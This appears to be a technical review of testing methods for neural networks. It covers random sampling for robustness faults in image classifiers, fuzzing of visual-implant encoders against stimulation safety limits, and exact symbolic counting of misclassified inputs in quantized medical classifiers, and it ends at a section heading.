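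MuL2 chooses a point on the surface by drawing a random number for each pixel from a normal distribution, then scaling the list to length *r*. This makes every direction equally likely. For a picture of just two pixels, draws of 3 and −4 have length 5, so with *r* = 10 the tool doubles them to 6 and −8. If the pixels started at 250 and 100, they become 256 and 92, which is not a valid picture because the maximum brightness is 255.

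When a pixel starts exactly at a limit, such as pure black, MuL2 reverses any change that would push it past that limit. When a pixel starts near a limit, the tool can either reject the whole altered picture or move the pixel back to the limit. In the example, moving it back gives pixel values of 255 and 92. That picture is possible, but it is about 9.4 from the original, so it is no longer on the surface.

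Downing and Bultan compared these options on two networks that classify digits and on ResNet-20, which classifies small colour photographs. They gave each network 1,000 correctly classified pictures and ran each variant for two hours.

| Variant | Rejected, LeNet1 | Faults, LeNet1 | Faults, LeNet5 | Faults, ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface, no handling of limits | 100% | 0 | 0 | 1,173 |
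| Surface, reject | 98.5% | 4,897 | 123 | 1,242 |
| Surface, move back | 0% | 10,798 | 554 | 1,655 |
| Whole ball, move back | 0% | 10,665 | 534 | 1,561 |

When MuL2 did not handle the limits on pixel values, it had to reject every altered digit. Most of an MNIST picture is black background, and a random change has an even chance of pushing a black pixel below the minimum value. With 600 black pixels, the chance that none of them falls below it is 1 in 2⁶⁰⁰. Colour photographs have fewer pixels at the extremes, and MuL2 rejected about half of the altered ones.

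Moving pixels back instead of rejecting pictures more than doubled the faults found in the digit networks and raised LeNet1's fault coverage from 20 pairs to 56. Given the geometry, there was little to gain from sampling the surface instead of the whole ball. Doing so changed the fault count by 1% to 6% and found one fewer pair on each digit network.

### Discarding samples between two labels

MuL2 handles class boundaries by looking for overlaps between the regions around differently labelled pictures. If an altered picture lies within *r* of both a 3 and a 5, the tool treats its correct class as uncertain and does not report a fault.

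This rule would rarely have applied at the radii in the table, so Downing and Bultan tested it with larger ones. With a radius of 11 on LeNet1, 20 minutes of sampling produced 15,573 apparent faults, and the rule removed the 279 that lay in overlapping regions. It removed 342 of 12,098 on LeNet5, and 184 of 5,158 on ResNet-20 with a radius of 3,500. The rule worked best when MuL2 ran the network first and checked for overlap only if the class had changed. Checking beforehand wasted time on pictures whose class did not change, and on LeNet5 it reduced the number of faults found from 11,756 to 6,826.

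So the rule removes between 2% and 4% of apparent faults. That could mean that few altered pictures cross a real boundary, but the rule would also remove few if it missed most of the crossings. There is good reason to suspect the second. A sample on the surface around one picture comes within *r* of another picture, at distance *D*, only if

*D* < 2*r* cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the direction of the random change and the direction of the other picture. Two random directions in 784 dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, and cos θ exceeds 0.1 only about once in 400 draws. The other picture would then usually have to be within a fifth of the radius for a sample to land in the overlap. Real digits are less extreme than this, because a black pixel can only get lighter, which tends to move a picture towards other digits. Still, two regions can overlap a good deal without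 random samples often landing there.

Labelled pictures from different classes are also far apart. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance between two pictures as the largest difference in any single pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The closest two MNIST training digits with different labels were 0.737 apart, while robustness experiments on MNIST typically allow changes of 0.1. At that radius, no regions with different labels overlap, so the rule would discard nothing.

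This can be harmful because the true class can change so close to a labelled picture. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels. They also examined a digit classifier that was mathematically guaranteed to keep the correct original class for 87% of test digits, as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.4. One of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand within this limit so that they seemed to show a different digit. The classifier agreed with a panel of human judges on only 12% of them, because it kept giving the old answer. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that even an infinitely large MNIST might not contain such digits, since its pictures are so tidy. In that case, no amount of labelled data would show where the true class changes.

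For such pictures, MuL2 would report a fault if the network correctly changed its answer from 3 to 5, unless a labelled 5 was near enough. It would miss the fault if the network wrongly kept answering 3, because it looks only for changes of class. The overlap rule can also make MuL2 discard real faults, such as when the network classifies a picture between a 3 and a 5 as an 8, which is wrong under either label.

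A better distance measure is unlikely to solve this. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that always puts pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Shared labels are a reasonable proxy when nothing else is available, and they require no extra work, but they mark only the boundaries that run between nearby examples.

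Asking people is more direct. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) call an input valid only if a person can confidently give it a label from the task. This is much stricter than MuL2's limits on pixel values, which random static would satisfy. They examined five test generators, including DeepXplore, with two automatic checkers and 220 human assessors. The automatic checkers accepted 84% of the generated pictures, but the pictures did not always keep their expected label.

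How often altered pictures keep their label depends heavily on the generator and the subject. *DILLEMA* (2025), which uses image-generating models to alter pictures, reports that people found only one changed label among 300 pictures. In its driving scenes, pedestrians were still present after the alteration in 84.6% of cases, though that figure rests on 13 usable answers. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) also reports how often people cannot decide, which measures the uncertain zone that MuL2 has to estimate. Downing and Bultan show several faulty digits that remain easy to read, but a similar study with human judges of their 390 traffic signs would be much more informative.

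### Why 390 faults is not a rate

The figure of 390 is given without the number of pictures tried. Even with that number, dividing would not give quantitative robustness, because MuL2's preferred method does not sample evenly. It moves pixels back to their limits, which concentrates samples at the edges of the possible range. Downing and Bultan acknowledge that this improves fault-finding but makes the sampling less uniform. A tester who wanted the unsafe share of the region could sample the whole ball and reject impossible pictures, but would have to discard 98.5% of the digits.

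Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, show what a proper estimate requires. Their tool, PROVERO, draws independent samples from a distribution that the tester specifies, and decides whether the share of wrong answers is below a threshold. The tester also sets a margin η and an acceptable chance of error δ. The simplest method needs more than

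12 ln(1/δ) / η²

samples. For a margin of 0.001 and a 1% chance of error, that is over 55 million, or more than 1,000 hours of computing for one large network. PROVERO reduces the cost by testing the threshold directly instead of first estimating the share precisely.

If the tool reported how many samples it ran, a tester could use the same kind of statistics to work out how often MuL2's own samples fail. The result would not be a failure rate on the road, since MuL2's alterations are random static.

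Fault counts from a fixed running time are also unreliable for comparing networks. In two hours at a radius of 4, testing found nearly 20 times as many faults in LeNet1 as in LeNet5, and Downing and Bultan conclude that LeNet5 is more robust. At a radius of 11, the ratio falls to 1.3. LeNet5 may well be more robust, but how much more depends on the radius, and a network that takes longer to run gets fewer tests in the same time.

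The 390 faulty pictures may also reflect fewer than 390 separate weaknesses. Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026), in *CAFD*, use "fault" to mean only the underlying cause, and call it highly misleading to compare testing methods by how many inputs fail. They use another network to extract visual features from the failing pictures, group similar pictures and count each group as one fault. Fault coverage is a correction that takes less computation but is cruder, since one cause can produce several wrong pairs and several causes can produce the same pair.

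### Comparing tools that count different things

Downing and Bultan report that MuL2 did better than the three other tools they compared it with. The tool least like MuL2 is DeepConcolic, which Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*. Concolic testing alternates between concrete runs and symbolic analysis. DeepConcolic runs the network on a picture, picks a neuron close to activating, and solves constraints to find a nearby picture that activates it. On MNIST it reached 97.6% neuron coverage, compared with 81% to 83% for DeepXplore, and some of its adversarial examples differed from a labelled picture by a single pixel.

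Both tools ran for ten hours on the same 100 digits. MuL2 found more faults, even though its region lay entirely inside DeepConcolic's. The comparison is loose because Downing and Bultan describe DeepConcolic as reporting any two nearby samples with different classes, including legitimate changes at a boundary. Sun and colleagues' paper gives a different rule, that a test picture should get the same class as the nearest labelled picture. This rule also approximates the boundary, but it has no uncertain zone. The tools were also designed for different purposes, since DeepConcolic spends its time solving for particular neurons. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, says this focus on neuron activations limits how effective concolic testing can be.

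Whether MuL2 outperformed DeepHunter depended on the radius. Both started from the same ten digits. DeepHunter found new wrong pairs quickly for about five minutes and then levelled off, while MuL2 kept finding more. MuL2 passed DeepHunter's fault coverage at a radius of 9.5 but not at 9, and passed its fault count only at 11. DeepHunter rotates, blurs and brightens pictures within its own limits, so no radius makes the two searches equivalent. MuL2 needs no picture-specific alterations, so a tester could also use it on other kinds of data.

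The third tool, DeepRover, is a fuzzing-based attack that Zhang, Hu and colleagues presented in *DeepRover* (2023). It is designed to fool an image classifier with as few queries as possible, and normally moves to the next picture once it succeeds. Downing and Bultan instead ran it repeatedly against the ImageNet classifier ResNet50, on pictures chosen at random from a set of 2,000. In two hours, MuL2 found more faults than DeepRover and had higher fault coverage.

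In their own two-hour test on ResNet50, also with 2,000 photographs, MuL2 found 1,310 faults in 132 pairs, including a tractor reclassified as a custard apple. Random sampling can therefore find faults even in pictures with about 150,000 pixel values. But a few fragile photographs could account for most of the 1,310, whereas DeepRover's normal procedure counts the different photographs an attacker could exploit.

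## Visual implants: searching for unsafe stimulation

In *Fuzzing the brain*, Downing, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested nine neural networks that choose the electrical pulses for simulated visual implants. Testers of image classifiers have to decide whether each altered picture should keep its original label. Testers of these networks don't have that problem, because the outputs are physical quantities and a limit on electric current applies whatever the picture shows.

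A visual implant gives some sight to a blind person by stimulating nerve cells that still work. A camera takes a picture, a computer converts it into pulses, and electrodes deliver the pulses to the retina or the part of the brain that processes vision. The person sees spots of light, called phosphenes. Existing implants help people find high-contrast objects and move around, but the vision they provide is crude and often distorted.

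Researchers hope neural networks can choose better pulses, and have begun to try this in people. UC Santa Barbara's *AI Brings Bionic Eye Research into Focus* (2026) describes an experiment with a blind participant who had electrodes temporarily implanted in the visual cortex. Michael Beyeler, who also worked on the fuzzing study, and other researchers used a deep-learning model to design the pulses, which gave them more control over how the neurons responded.

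### From a camera image to electrode pulses

The retinal encoder in the fuzzing study, the network that converts the picture into pulses, comes from Granley, Chalk and colleagues (2023), in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Deep Stimulus Encoding in Visual Prostheses*. It controls a 15-by-15 grid of electrodes on the retina. For each electrode, it sets the strength of the current (amplitude), the number of pulses per second (frequency) and the length of each pulse, so a single picture produces 675 numbers.

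Nobody knows the right 675 numbers for a given picture, so developers cannot train the encoder on correct examples. They use a second program, a percept model, to predict what a person would see. In this model each electrode produces an oval blob of light. The blob's size, shape and brightness depend on the pulses and on 13 numbers that describe the patient, such as the usual size of a phosphene and the position of the implant. The model adds up the blobs to make a picture. Training then adjusts the encoder *E* to reduce the average of

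*d*(*t*, *f*(*E*(*t*, φ), φ)),

where *t* is the target picture, φ is the patient's 13 numbers, *f* is the percept model and *d* measures how much two pictures differ.

This loss compares only pictures, so two sets of pulses that lead to the same predicted picture get the same loss, even if one would injure the retina. Granley and colleagues also warn that an encoder may learn to exploit errors in the percept model and produce pulses that work in simulation but fail in patients.

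The loss is also only a rough guide to how well people would see. In *Evaluating Deep Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Retinal Implants Using Sighted Participants*, Schoinas, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) asked 17 sighted students to stand in for implant users. The students repeatedly chose the better likeness of a handwritten digit from two simulated views, and a program used their choices to tune the 13 numbers. Earlier work had used a simulated user that favoured the view with the lower error. The students agreed with the simulated user only about half the time, no better than chance. They still strongly preferred the tuned encoder's views to those from an untuned one, so the tuning was helping in some way that the error did not capture well.

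The cortical encoder comes from *Towards biologically plausible phosphene simulation* (van der Grinten, de Ruyter van Steveninck and colleagues, 2024). Its training also uses simulated phosphenes and rewards a close match to the target picture. It sets the pulse amplitudes for 60 electrodes in the visual cortex, while the pulse frequency and length are fixed.

### Four limits on the pulses

Each pulse has two halves of equal length, with the current flowing first one way and then the other, so that no net charge builds up. Write *p* for the length of one half in milliseconds, *f* for the frequency in pulses per second and *a* for the amplitude. Downing and colleagues set four limits, and a positive value of any of these expressions is a violation:

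- Impossible pulse: 2*p* − 1000/*f*
- Charge on one electrode: *p* × *a* − ε₁
- Total current: Σ *a*ᵢ − ε₂
- Active electrodes: Σ [*a*ᵢ > 0] − ε₃

The sums run over all electrodes, and the square bracket is 1 if an electrode is on and 0 if it is off. The three thresholds differ between the two kinds of implant.

| Threshold | Retinal | Cortical |
|---|---|---|
| Charge on one electrode, ε₁ | 0.628 microcoulombs | 0.0204 microcoulombs |
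| Total current, ε₂ | 6 milliamps | 3.6 milliamps |
| Active electrodes, ε₃ | 100 of 225 | 30 of 60 |

The first limit ensures that each pulse fits in the time available. At 100 pulses per second, each pulse has 10 milliseconds, so each half of the pulse can last at most 5 milliseconds. If an encoder specified 6, the implant's response would depend on its other software. The charge limit prevents chemical damage where the electrode touches the tissue. A current of 1 milliamp delivers 1 microcoulomb per millisecond. The total-current limit protects the hardware and keeps current from spreading to unintended areas. The limit on active electrodes reduces interference between them and saves power.

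These formulas simplify the biology. *Stress-Based Assessment of Bio-Inspired Phosphene Vision Encoding* reviews the safety research and explains that injury depends on total charge and charge density together, and on the electrode's material and shape. The retinal charge limit comes from the surgeon's manual for the Argus II, an earlier implant, and reflects its electrode geometry, so a different array would need its own limit.

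The total-current formula also assumes that all the electrodes fire at once. The same review describes a study in which electrodes fired in turn in a checkerboard pattern, which reduced the current at any one moment without making objects harder to recognise. An implant that worked this way could safely deliver some patterns that Downing and colleagues would count as violations.

### Filling the bins for one electrode

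The fuzzer makes ten altered copies of each picture it selects, using much the same kinds of changes as DeepHunter. DeepHunter sets aside pictures that cause faults, but this fuzzer returns any picture that raises coverage to the pool, even if the picture has just caused a violation. It can therefore alter that picture further to search for a worse violation.

(The rule for selecting pictures seems to contain a misprint. It reverses the condition in DeepHunter's formula, which would bring back the negative "probabilities" that the condition prevents. The accompanying text also describes the rule as favouring pictures that have led to violations, whereas the formula counts only how often the fuzzer has selected them.)

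Downing and colleagues devised six coverage measures, and two of them did best. The first, VO-KMVP, tracks how close the outputs come to each limit and how far they go past it. It divides each quantity by its limit, so that 1 means exactly at the limit. For charge the ratio is *p* × *a*/ε₁, and for the timing of the pulse it is 2*pf*/1000. The measure splits the range of each ratio into *K* equal bins and counts the bins that at least one test has reached:

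coverage = bins reached / (*K* × (*A* + *E* × *n*)),

where *A* is the number of limits on the whole array, *E* the number of limits on each electrode and *n* the number of electrodes.

The second, VO-KMOC, ignores the limits and tracks how much of the output range the tests have reached. It resembles DeepGauge's *k*-multisection coverage, with outputs in place of neurons. A preliminary run on a set of pictures finds the lowest and highest value of every output, and the measure splits each of those ranges into *K* bins:

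coverage = bins reached / (*K* × number of outputs).

Take a single retinal electrode and let *K* = 4. Suppose the ratios run from 0 to 2, so the bins for VO-KMVP begin at 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Suppose also that the preliminary run gave frequencies from 0 to 200 pulses per second, half-pulses from 0 to 8 milliseconds and amplitudes from 0 to 200 microamps. Six pictures lead to these outputs:

| Test | Frequency | Half-pulse (ms) | Amplitude (µA) | Timing ratio | Charge ratio |
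|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1.5 | 90 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 90 | 4.5 | 110 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 140 | 4.5 | 160 | 1.26 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 135 | 4.6 | 158 | 1.24 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 160 | 1.0 | 90 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 140 | 5.8 | 165 | 1.62 | 1.52 |

The first three tests reach the first three bins of each ratio, so VO-KMVP is 6/8. The same tests reach three of the four frequency bins, two of the duration bins and three of the amplitude bins, so VO-KMOC is 8/12.

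Test 4 breaks both limits, so the fuzzer records the violation. It does not keep the picture, which is nearly a copy of Test 3 and reaches no new bin under either measure. Test 5 is safe and reaches a new frequency bin, so only a fuzzer guided by VO-KMOC would keep it. Only a fuzzer guided by VO-KMVP would keep Test 6, because its three outputs fall in bins already reached but together take both ratios into the top bin, which completes VO-KMVP for this electrode.

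Values above the range also go into the top bin, so a charge of 50 times the limit would count the same as Test 6. On the full retinal array, VO-KMVP tracks 452 ratios, of which 450 belong to single electrodes and two describe the whole array. A picture is therefore much more likely to be added to the pool for producing new behavior on one electrode than for raising the total current.

The choice of *K* also matters. With too few bins, almost nothing counts as new and the fuzzer keeps working from its original pictures, while with too many, almost everything counts as new. Downing and colleagues chose *K* for their own measures in short trial runs, based on the number and type of violations found with each value. For the neuron-coverage measures they used settings from earlier papers, which gives their own measures some advantage in the comparison.

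### Why variety matters

A fuzzer can reach a high violation count by finding one picture that produces an impossible pulse and altering it slightly thousands of times, so Downing and colleagues also measure in two ways how varied the violations are.

One score looks at the pictures. A standard image-recognition network, VGG16, converts each violating picture into a list of features, and the lists become the rows of a matrix *A*. The score, geometric diversity, is

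det(*A* *A*ᵀ),

which grows as the lists point in more different directions. For two pictures with the lists (1, 0) and (1, 0), it is 0. For (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) it is 0.36, and for (1, 0) and (0, 1) it is 1.

For each electrode, the other score takes the amount by which the timing and the charge exceed their limits, with 0 for a safe value, and adds the amplitude. It then calculates the standard deviation of these numbers across violations. The printed formula leaves out the squaring step, without which the differences from the mean would always add up to zero. Both scores depend on the number of pictures, so Downing and colleagues calculated them on five random groups of 200 violations and took the average.

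The second score is biased as a comparison of the search strategies, because a fuzzer guided by VO-KMVP should do well on it. Such a fuzzer keeps pictures that take an electrode's timing or charge into a new bin, and the score rises when timing and charge violations vary in size. Geometric diversity is a more independent check, because neither of the two leading measures is based on the pictures themselves.

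### Comparing the search strategies

The comparison covered 15 strategies: the six new measures, five kinds of neuron coverage and four baselines without a coverage measure. One baseline altered only the original images, another kept every altered image, and a third used random images. The fourth, local perturbation, made many small changes to the image with the most violations.

Each strategy ran for the same amount of time, so strategies that took longer to calculate coverage ran fewer tests. This is a fair comparison for a developer with a deadline, but it mixes the quality of the guidance with its speed. Downing and colleagues averaged the results over three simulated users and six sets of starting pictures, three from the encoder's training data and three from ImageNet.

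They rescaled the number of violations and the diversity to a common range, then averaged the two into a combined score. VO-KMVP and VO-KMOC did best on both implants. Because some patients may tolerate less stimulation than others, Downing and colleagues also lowered each of the three thresholds by 10% in turn, and the order of the leading strategies stayed the same. These are the ranges of the combined scores in those three tests:

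| Strategy | Retinal | Cortical |
|---|---|---|
| VO-KMVP | 0.93–0.98 | 0.92–0.94 |
| VO-KMOC | 0.81–0.83 | 0.93–1.01 |
| Best baseline | 0.49–0.50 | 0.90–0.93 |
| Best neuron coverage | 0.32 | 0.40–0.41 |

The two baselines that alter pictures without using coverage allow a comparison between similar fuzzers with and without feedback, which much of the research on image classifiers lacked. Neuron coverage did poorly. On the retinal encoder, even its best version scored below random images, and on the cortical encoder it scored less than half as much as a fuzzer that kept everything.

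The evidence for the new measures is strong on the retinal encoder, where both were far ahead of the best baseline, but weak on the cortical encoder. There, the best baseline, which kept every altered picture, came within about 0.01 of VO-KMVP in two of the three tests. With only six sets of starting pictures, that gap is too small to show that VO-KMVP helped.

Local perturbation found the most violations, but they were the least varied. Downing and colleagues left it out of their charts as an outlier, with a violation score of 1.60 and a diversity score of −0.78 on the retinal encoder, and 2.80 and −0.94 on the cortical one. These scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1 because the scaling excludes this strategy. Averaging the two scores, as for the other strategies, gives 0.41 for the retinal encoder but 0.93 for the cortical encoder, which is close to the highest averages. Few developers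 would want thousands of copies of one violation, so the combined score is probably flawed, because an average lets a very large count make up for a lack of variety.

### What 10,000 ordinary test pictures missed

Downing and colleagues also checked the four limits on the pictures they used to calculate validation loss. The fuzzer found inputs that make the retinal encoder produce an impossible pulse, but none of the 10,000 test pictures did, so a developer who checked only those pictures might have concluded that the encoder never produces one.

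The two findings are compatible, because 10,000 results without a violation cannot rule out a rare one. The fuzzer proved that impossible pulses can occur, but it did not measure how often they would occur.

The same check did find other violations on the ordinary pictures, but fewer than fuzzing found, because it couldn't make new pictures. Developers can therefore find some of the violations that validation loss misses without a fuzzer. If they already have the held-out pictures, running the four formulas on the encoder's outputs takes very little extra work, so it makes sense to do that before fuzzing.

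### Losses and violations of nine encoders

Downing and colleagues then used VO-KMVP to compare six retinal encoders and three cortical ones. Several were trained with an extra penalty. A frequency penalty, for instance, adds the squares of the frequencies to the loss, so the encoder learns to use high frequencies only where they improve the picture enough to offset the penalty. The table compares each variant's violations with those of the baseline for its implant.

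| Encoder | Validation loss | Violations found |
|---|---|---|
| Original retinal | 0.0500* | Over 500,000 for timing and charge |
| Retinal baseline | 0.0625 | |
| With duration penalty | 0.0703 | Fewer overall; less often for charge, more often for total current |
| With frequency penalty | 0.0537 | Fewer overall |
| With both penalties | 0.0592 | Fewer overall; less often for timing, more often for charge |
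| With frequency cap | 0.0628 | Largest reduction for timing |
| Cortical baseline | 0.074 | |
| With penalty for using neighbouring electrodes | 0.083 | Less often for active electrodes |
| With model of interaction between neighbours | 0.088 | Less often for active electrodes |

The loss of 0.0500 in the first row can't be reliably compared with the others until someone explains the asterisk beside it. Both the journal and the 2025 preprint print the asterisk without a footnote. The later retinal encoders had more training data and a different treatment of pulse duration, so the asterisk may mean that the original encoder's loss came from other pictures or another calculation. The original encoder had the lowest loss and by far the most violations, but without that explanation, this is not clear evidence that a low loss can be misleading.

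The figure of 500,000 is also ambiguous. Downing and colleagues define a violation as an input, but they call these 500,000 "events", so they may have counted each electrode separately. If so, one picture could produce up to 450 events, two for each of the 225 electrodes, and 500,000 events could come from as few as 1,112 pictures.

The other five retinal encoders make a better comparison. The frequency penalty reduced violations and lowered the loss by 14%, so the encoder with the lowest loss was also safer than the baseline. A developer who looked only at the loss would have made a reasonable choice here, but among the cortical encoders would have picked the baseline, which activated too many electrodes more often than either alternative.

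The relationship between loss and violations also depends on the limit. Among the five retinal encoders, those with a lower loss tended to have fewer total-current violations but more charge violations. Five encoders are too few to establish either trend, and Downing and colleagues list only one loss for each, so some of the differences may come from chance in training. Still, the results fit the formula for the loss. Because the loss does not measure charge or current, a lower loss can come with more violations or fewer, so it does not indicate whether an encoder is safe.

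The penalties probably had mixed effects because amplitude, frequency and duration all affect how bright a phosphene looks. An encoder that has to shorten its pulses can therefore keep the picture bright by making them stronger. Stronger pulses raise the total current, and the encoder with the duration penalty did get worse on that measure. A developer who checked only the charge limit would have thought that this penalty had worked.

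Downing and colleagues draw two conclusions that seem to conflict with their results. They write that duration penalties alone "had limited effect", but their results list the duration penalty among those that consistently reduced violations. Both statements can be true if the reduction was small. They also write that models with interaction between electrodes tended to "amplify unsafe amplitudes", but the cortical encoder with such a model exceeded the limit on active electrodes less often. Both can be true if the encoder used fewer electrodes and drove each one harder, because that limit does not depend on the strength of the current. Violation counts for each limit, reported in the text with the amplitudes, would resolve both questions.

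### How far over the limit?

Counting violations treats a charge 1% over the limit the same as one at double the limit. For the baseline cortical encoder, Downing and colleagues therefore sorted violations by size, calling them marginal up to 5% over the limit, moderate up to 30% and catastrophic beyond that. These boundaries are illustrative, because nobody yet knows what harm each level would do to a patient. For total current and the number of active electrodes, larger violations were rarer than small ones.

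Charge behaved differently. An electrode that exceeded its charge limit was most likely to reach the encoder's maximum of 21.76 nanocoulombs. That is 6.7% above the limit of 20.4, so no charge violation could be catastrophic. A developer could also remove every charge violation from this encoder, without any search, by lowering the maximum by about 6%. The fuzzer's count therefore mainly reflects how often the encoder sets an electrode to the maximum charge.

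### Between a violation and a patient

These counts all depend on the running time, the starting pictures and the alterations, so none of them is a rate. Giving every encoder the same test makes the comparison fairer, but the ranking might change with a different test, just as the gap between two digit classifiers depended on MuL2's radius.

The ImageNet starting pictures are unlike the encoders' training data. They can still be a fair test, because an implant's camera will see streets and kitchens, and a photograph may resemble those more than a training picture does. Sheared and noisy versions of the photograph are harder to justify as test inputs. Downing and colleagues average the results over both kinds of starting picture, so their totals do not show how many violations depend on starting from an unfamiliar picture.

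The fuzzer also alters only the picture that the retinal encoder receives, not the patient's 13 numbers, and it uses three simulated users. Those numbers vary widely. In Granley and colleagues' model, the size of a phosphene can range from 1.5 to 8 degrees of the visual field, and the implant can sit up to 30 degrees off its intended angle in either direction.

The 13 numbers would also change during fitting. In the procedure that Schoinas and colleagues tested, each person compares two settings 60 times, so a patient could receive pulses under as many as 120 settings. The program includes one setting in each pair because it is unsure how the person will react to it. Unusual pulses therefore seem especially likely during fitting, and a fuzzer would test this stage if it altered the 13 numbers along with the picture.

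Even if a violation occurred in use, it would not usually reach the patient, because the implant's built-in software, or firmware, reduces or drops unsafe pulses. Downing and colleagues accept that this prevents immediate harm but point out that it hides whether the encoder was behaving safely. When the firmware weakens a pulse, it also changes the phosphene the patient sees, so the validation loss no longer describes the picture that the implant delivers. For an implant with reliable firmware, a high violation count may therefore indicate a risk of poor vision more than of injury.

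Downing and colleagues did not test any hardware. Their simulation leaves out the electrical resistance of the electrodes, the heat they produce and the response of the tissue over months or years. It also checks each picture separately, whereas an implant stimulates the same tissue repeatedly. They propose running the tests with real devices connected, and note that finding harm from a sequence of pulses might require other ways of altering the inputs.

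### Building the limits into training

If the limits are known in advance, developers can also include them in training. In *End-to-end learning of safe stimulation parameters for cortical neuroprosthetic vision*, Küçükoğlu, Rueckauer and colleagues (2025) present a way to train a cortical encoder while enforcing biological safety limits and the technical limits of the hardware. Downing and colleagues group this with other work that treats safety as reducing current or charge during training. They object that such training does not check whether the finished encoder stays within its limits, particularly on unfamiliar pictures.

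The objection is right about penalties, because a penalty is one more term in an average and so cannot rule out a few dangerous outputs. All the penalized encoders in the fuzzing study still produced violations.

It is much weaker against a hard limit on the output. An encoder's last step could cap each amplitude at ε₁/*p*. In Test 3 above, where half a pulse lasts 4.5 milliseconds, this would reduce the amplitude from 160 microamps to just under 140. No picture, however strange, could then make the encoder exceed the charge limit. Firmware can apply the same cap, but an encoder trained with the limit in place can learn to make up for the lost brightness in other ways.

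The frequency cap is the closest thing to a hard limit among the retinal encoders. It reduced impossible pulses the most and raised the loss by only 0.5%. It did not rule them out, because whether a pulse fits depends on its length as well as its frequency. With a cap of 100 pulses per second, for example, a half-pulse of 6 milliseconds would still be too long. A limit on 2*pf*/1000 itself would rule out impossible pulses.

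All four limits are simple enough to enforce in this way, so fuzzing is less necessary for them than Downing and colleagues suggest. It would still be useful for checking that a developer had programmed the limits correctly, and it could show how often an encoder reaches them. The case for fuzzing is stronger for limits that nobody can write as a formula on a single output, such as a limit on tissue heating over an hour of use, because a tester has to run the system to find out what happens.

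## Small medical classifiers: counting every misclassified input

A fuzzer can show that an implant's encoder sometimes produces an impossible pulse, but not what share of inputs lead to one. For a small network and a limited region of inputs, symbolic execution and model counting can together count such inputs exactly. In *Quantitative Symbolic Robustness Verification for Quantized Neural Networks*, Downing, Eiers and colleagues (2024) present VerQ2, which does this for classifiers, and test it on medical data. They have in mind devices such as implants, which must run on little power and may act on a network's decision without asking a doctor.

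### Treating each neuron as a branch

Symbolic execution follows the branches of a program, and a neural network normally has none. Gopinath, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks*, found branches in the last step of a neuron's calculation. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant called the bias. In many networks it then applies a function called ReLU (short for rectified linear unit), which replaces a negative sum with 0 and leaves a positive one alone:

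ReLU(*s*) = max(*s*, 0).

A programmer could write this as "if the sum is above 0, output the sum; otherwise output 0". Each neuron is then a branch, and a path through the network is a list of which neurons are on and which are off.

Along a single path, the network only adds and multiplies by fixed numbers, so each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Gopinath and colleagues used this in a tool called DeepCheck and tried it on a small digit classifier with 92% accuracy. DeepCheck followed the path of one image of a 3 and calculated how much each pixel contributed to the score for 3. The pixels that mattered most traced the shape of the digit. The tool then treated one pixel at a time as an unknown and used a constraint solver to look for a value that would change the image's class but keep it on the same path. This worked for exactly one pixel, and turning it black made the network classify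 the image as an 8. The 39 most important pixels form 741 pairs, and changing both pixels could change the class for 93 of them.

DeepCheck followed only one path per picture because building and solving even one path condition took a lot of computation. It would therefore miss a change to the picture that causes a misclassification by switching a neuron on or off. To count every misclassified input, a tool has to follow every path that an input in the region can take.

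### A count by hand

Take a network with two inputs, *x*₀ and *x*₁, which are whole numbers from 0 to 3. It has one neuron, *h* = ReLU(*x*₀ − *x*₁), and its class changes when *h* is at least 2. The known input is (0, 0), and the region is all 16 possible inputs. These are the values of *h*:

| | *x*₁ = 0 | *x*₁ = 1 | *x*₁ = 2 | *x*₁ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₀ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *x*₀ = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
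| *x*₀ = 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *x*₀ = 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The path on which the neuron is off has the condition *x*₀ − *x*₁ ≤ 0. Ten inputs follow it, and none of them changes class because *h* is always 0. The other 6 inputs follow the path on which the neuron is on, which has the condition *x*₀ − *x*₁ > 0. Three of these also meet the condition for a change of class, *x*₀ − *x*₁ ≥ 2: (2, 0), (3, 0) and (3, 1). Quantitative robustness is therefore 13/16, or about 0.81.

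Each input follows exactly one path, so adding the counts from different paths never counts an input twice. Counting 16 inputs doesn't require a special tool, but a model counter can work from the inequalities alone, and these don't get longer when the inputs range from 0 to 3,000 instead of 0 to 3.

### Networks with rounded numbers

VerQ2 works on quantized networks, which store their numbers with only a few bits. Quantization saves power and memory by replacing floating-point arithmetic (a computer's usual way of handling fractions) with integer arithmetic, according to *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*. The networks in Downing and colleagues' tests use 8 bits for each number, 4 of them after the binary point. Such numbers run from −8 to 7.9375 in steps of 1/16. For example, 2.75 is 0010.1100 in binary, and removing the point gives the integer 44, because 2.75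 is 44 sixteenths.

Quantization helps the tester because every value is an integer and every region holds a finite number of inputs. But tests of the original network do not establish how the quantized one behaves. Zhang, Song and Sun note that quantizing a network usually reduces its accuracy only slightly, yet can invalidate safety properties proved for the original. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2025) point out in *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications* that a network's classifications can change even when developers train it with quantization in mind. Testers also have to account for rounding, because ignoring it has led to wrong conclusions about whether a network is correct, according to *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*.

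### How VerQ2 follows the paths

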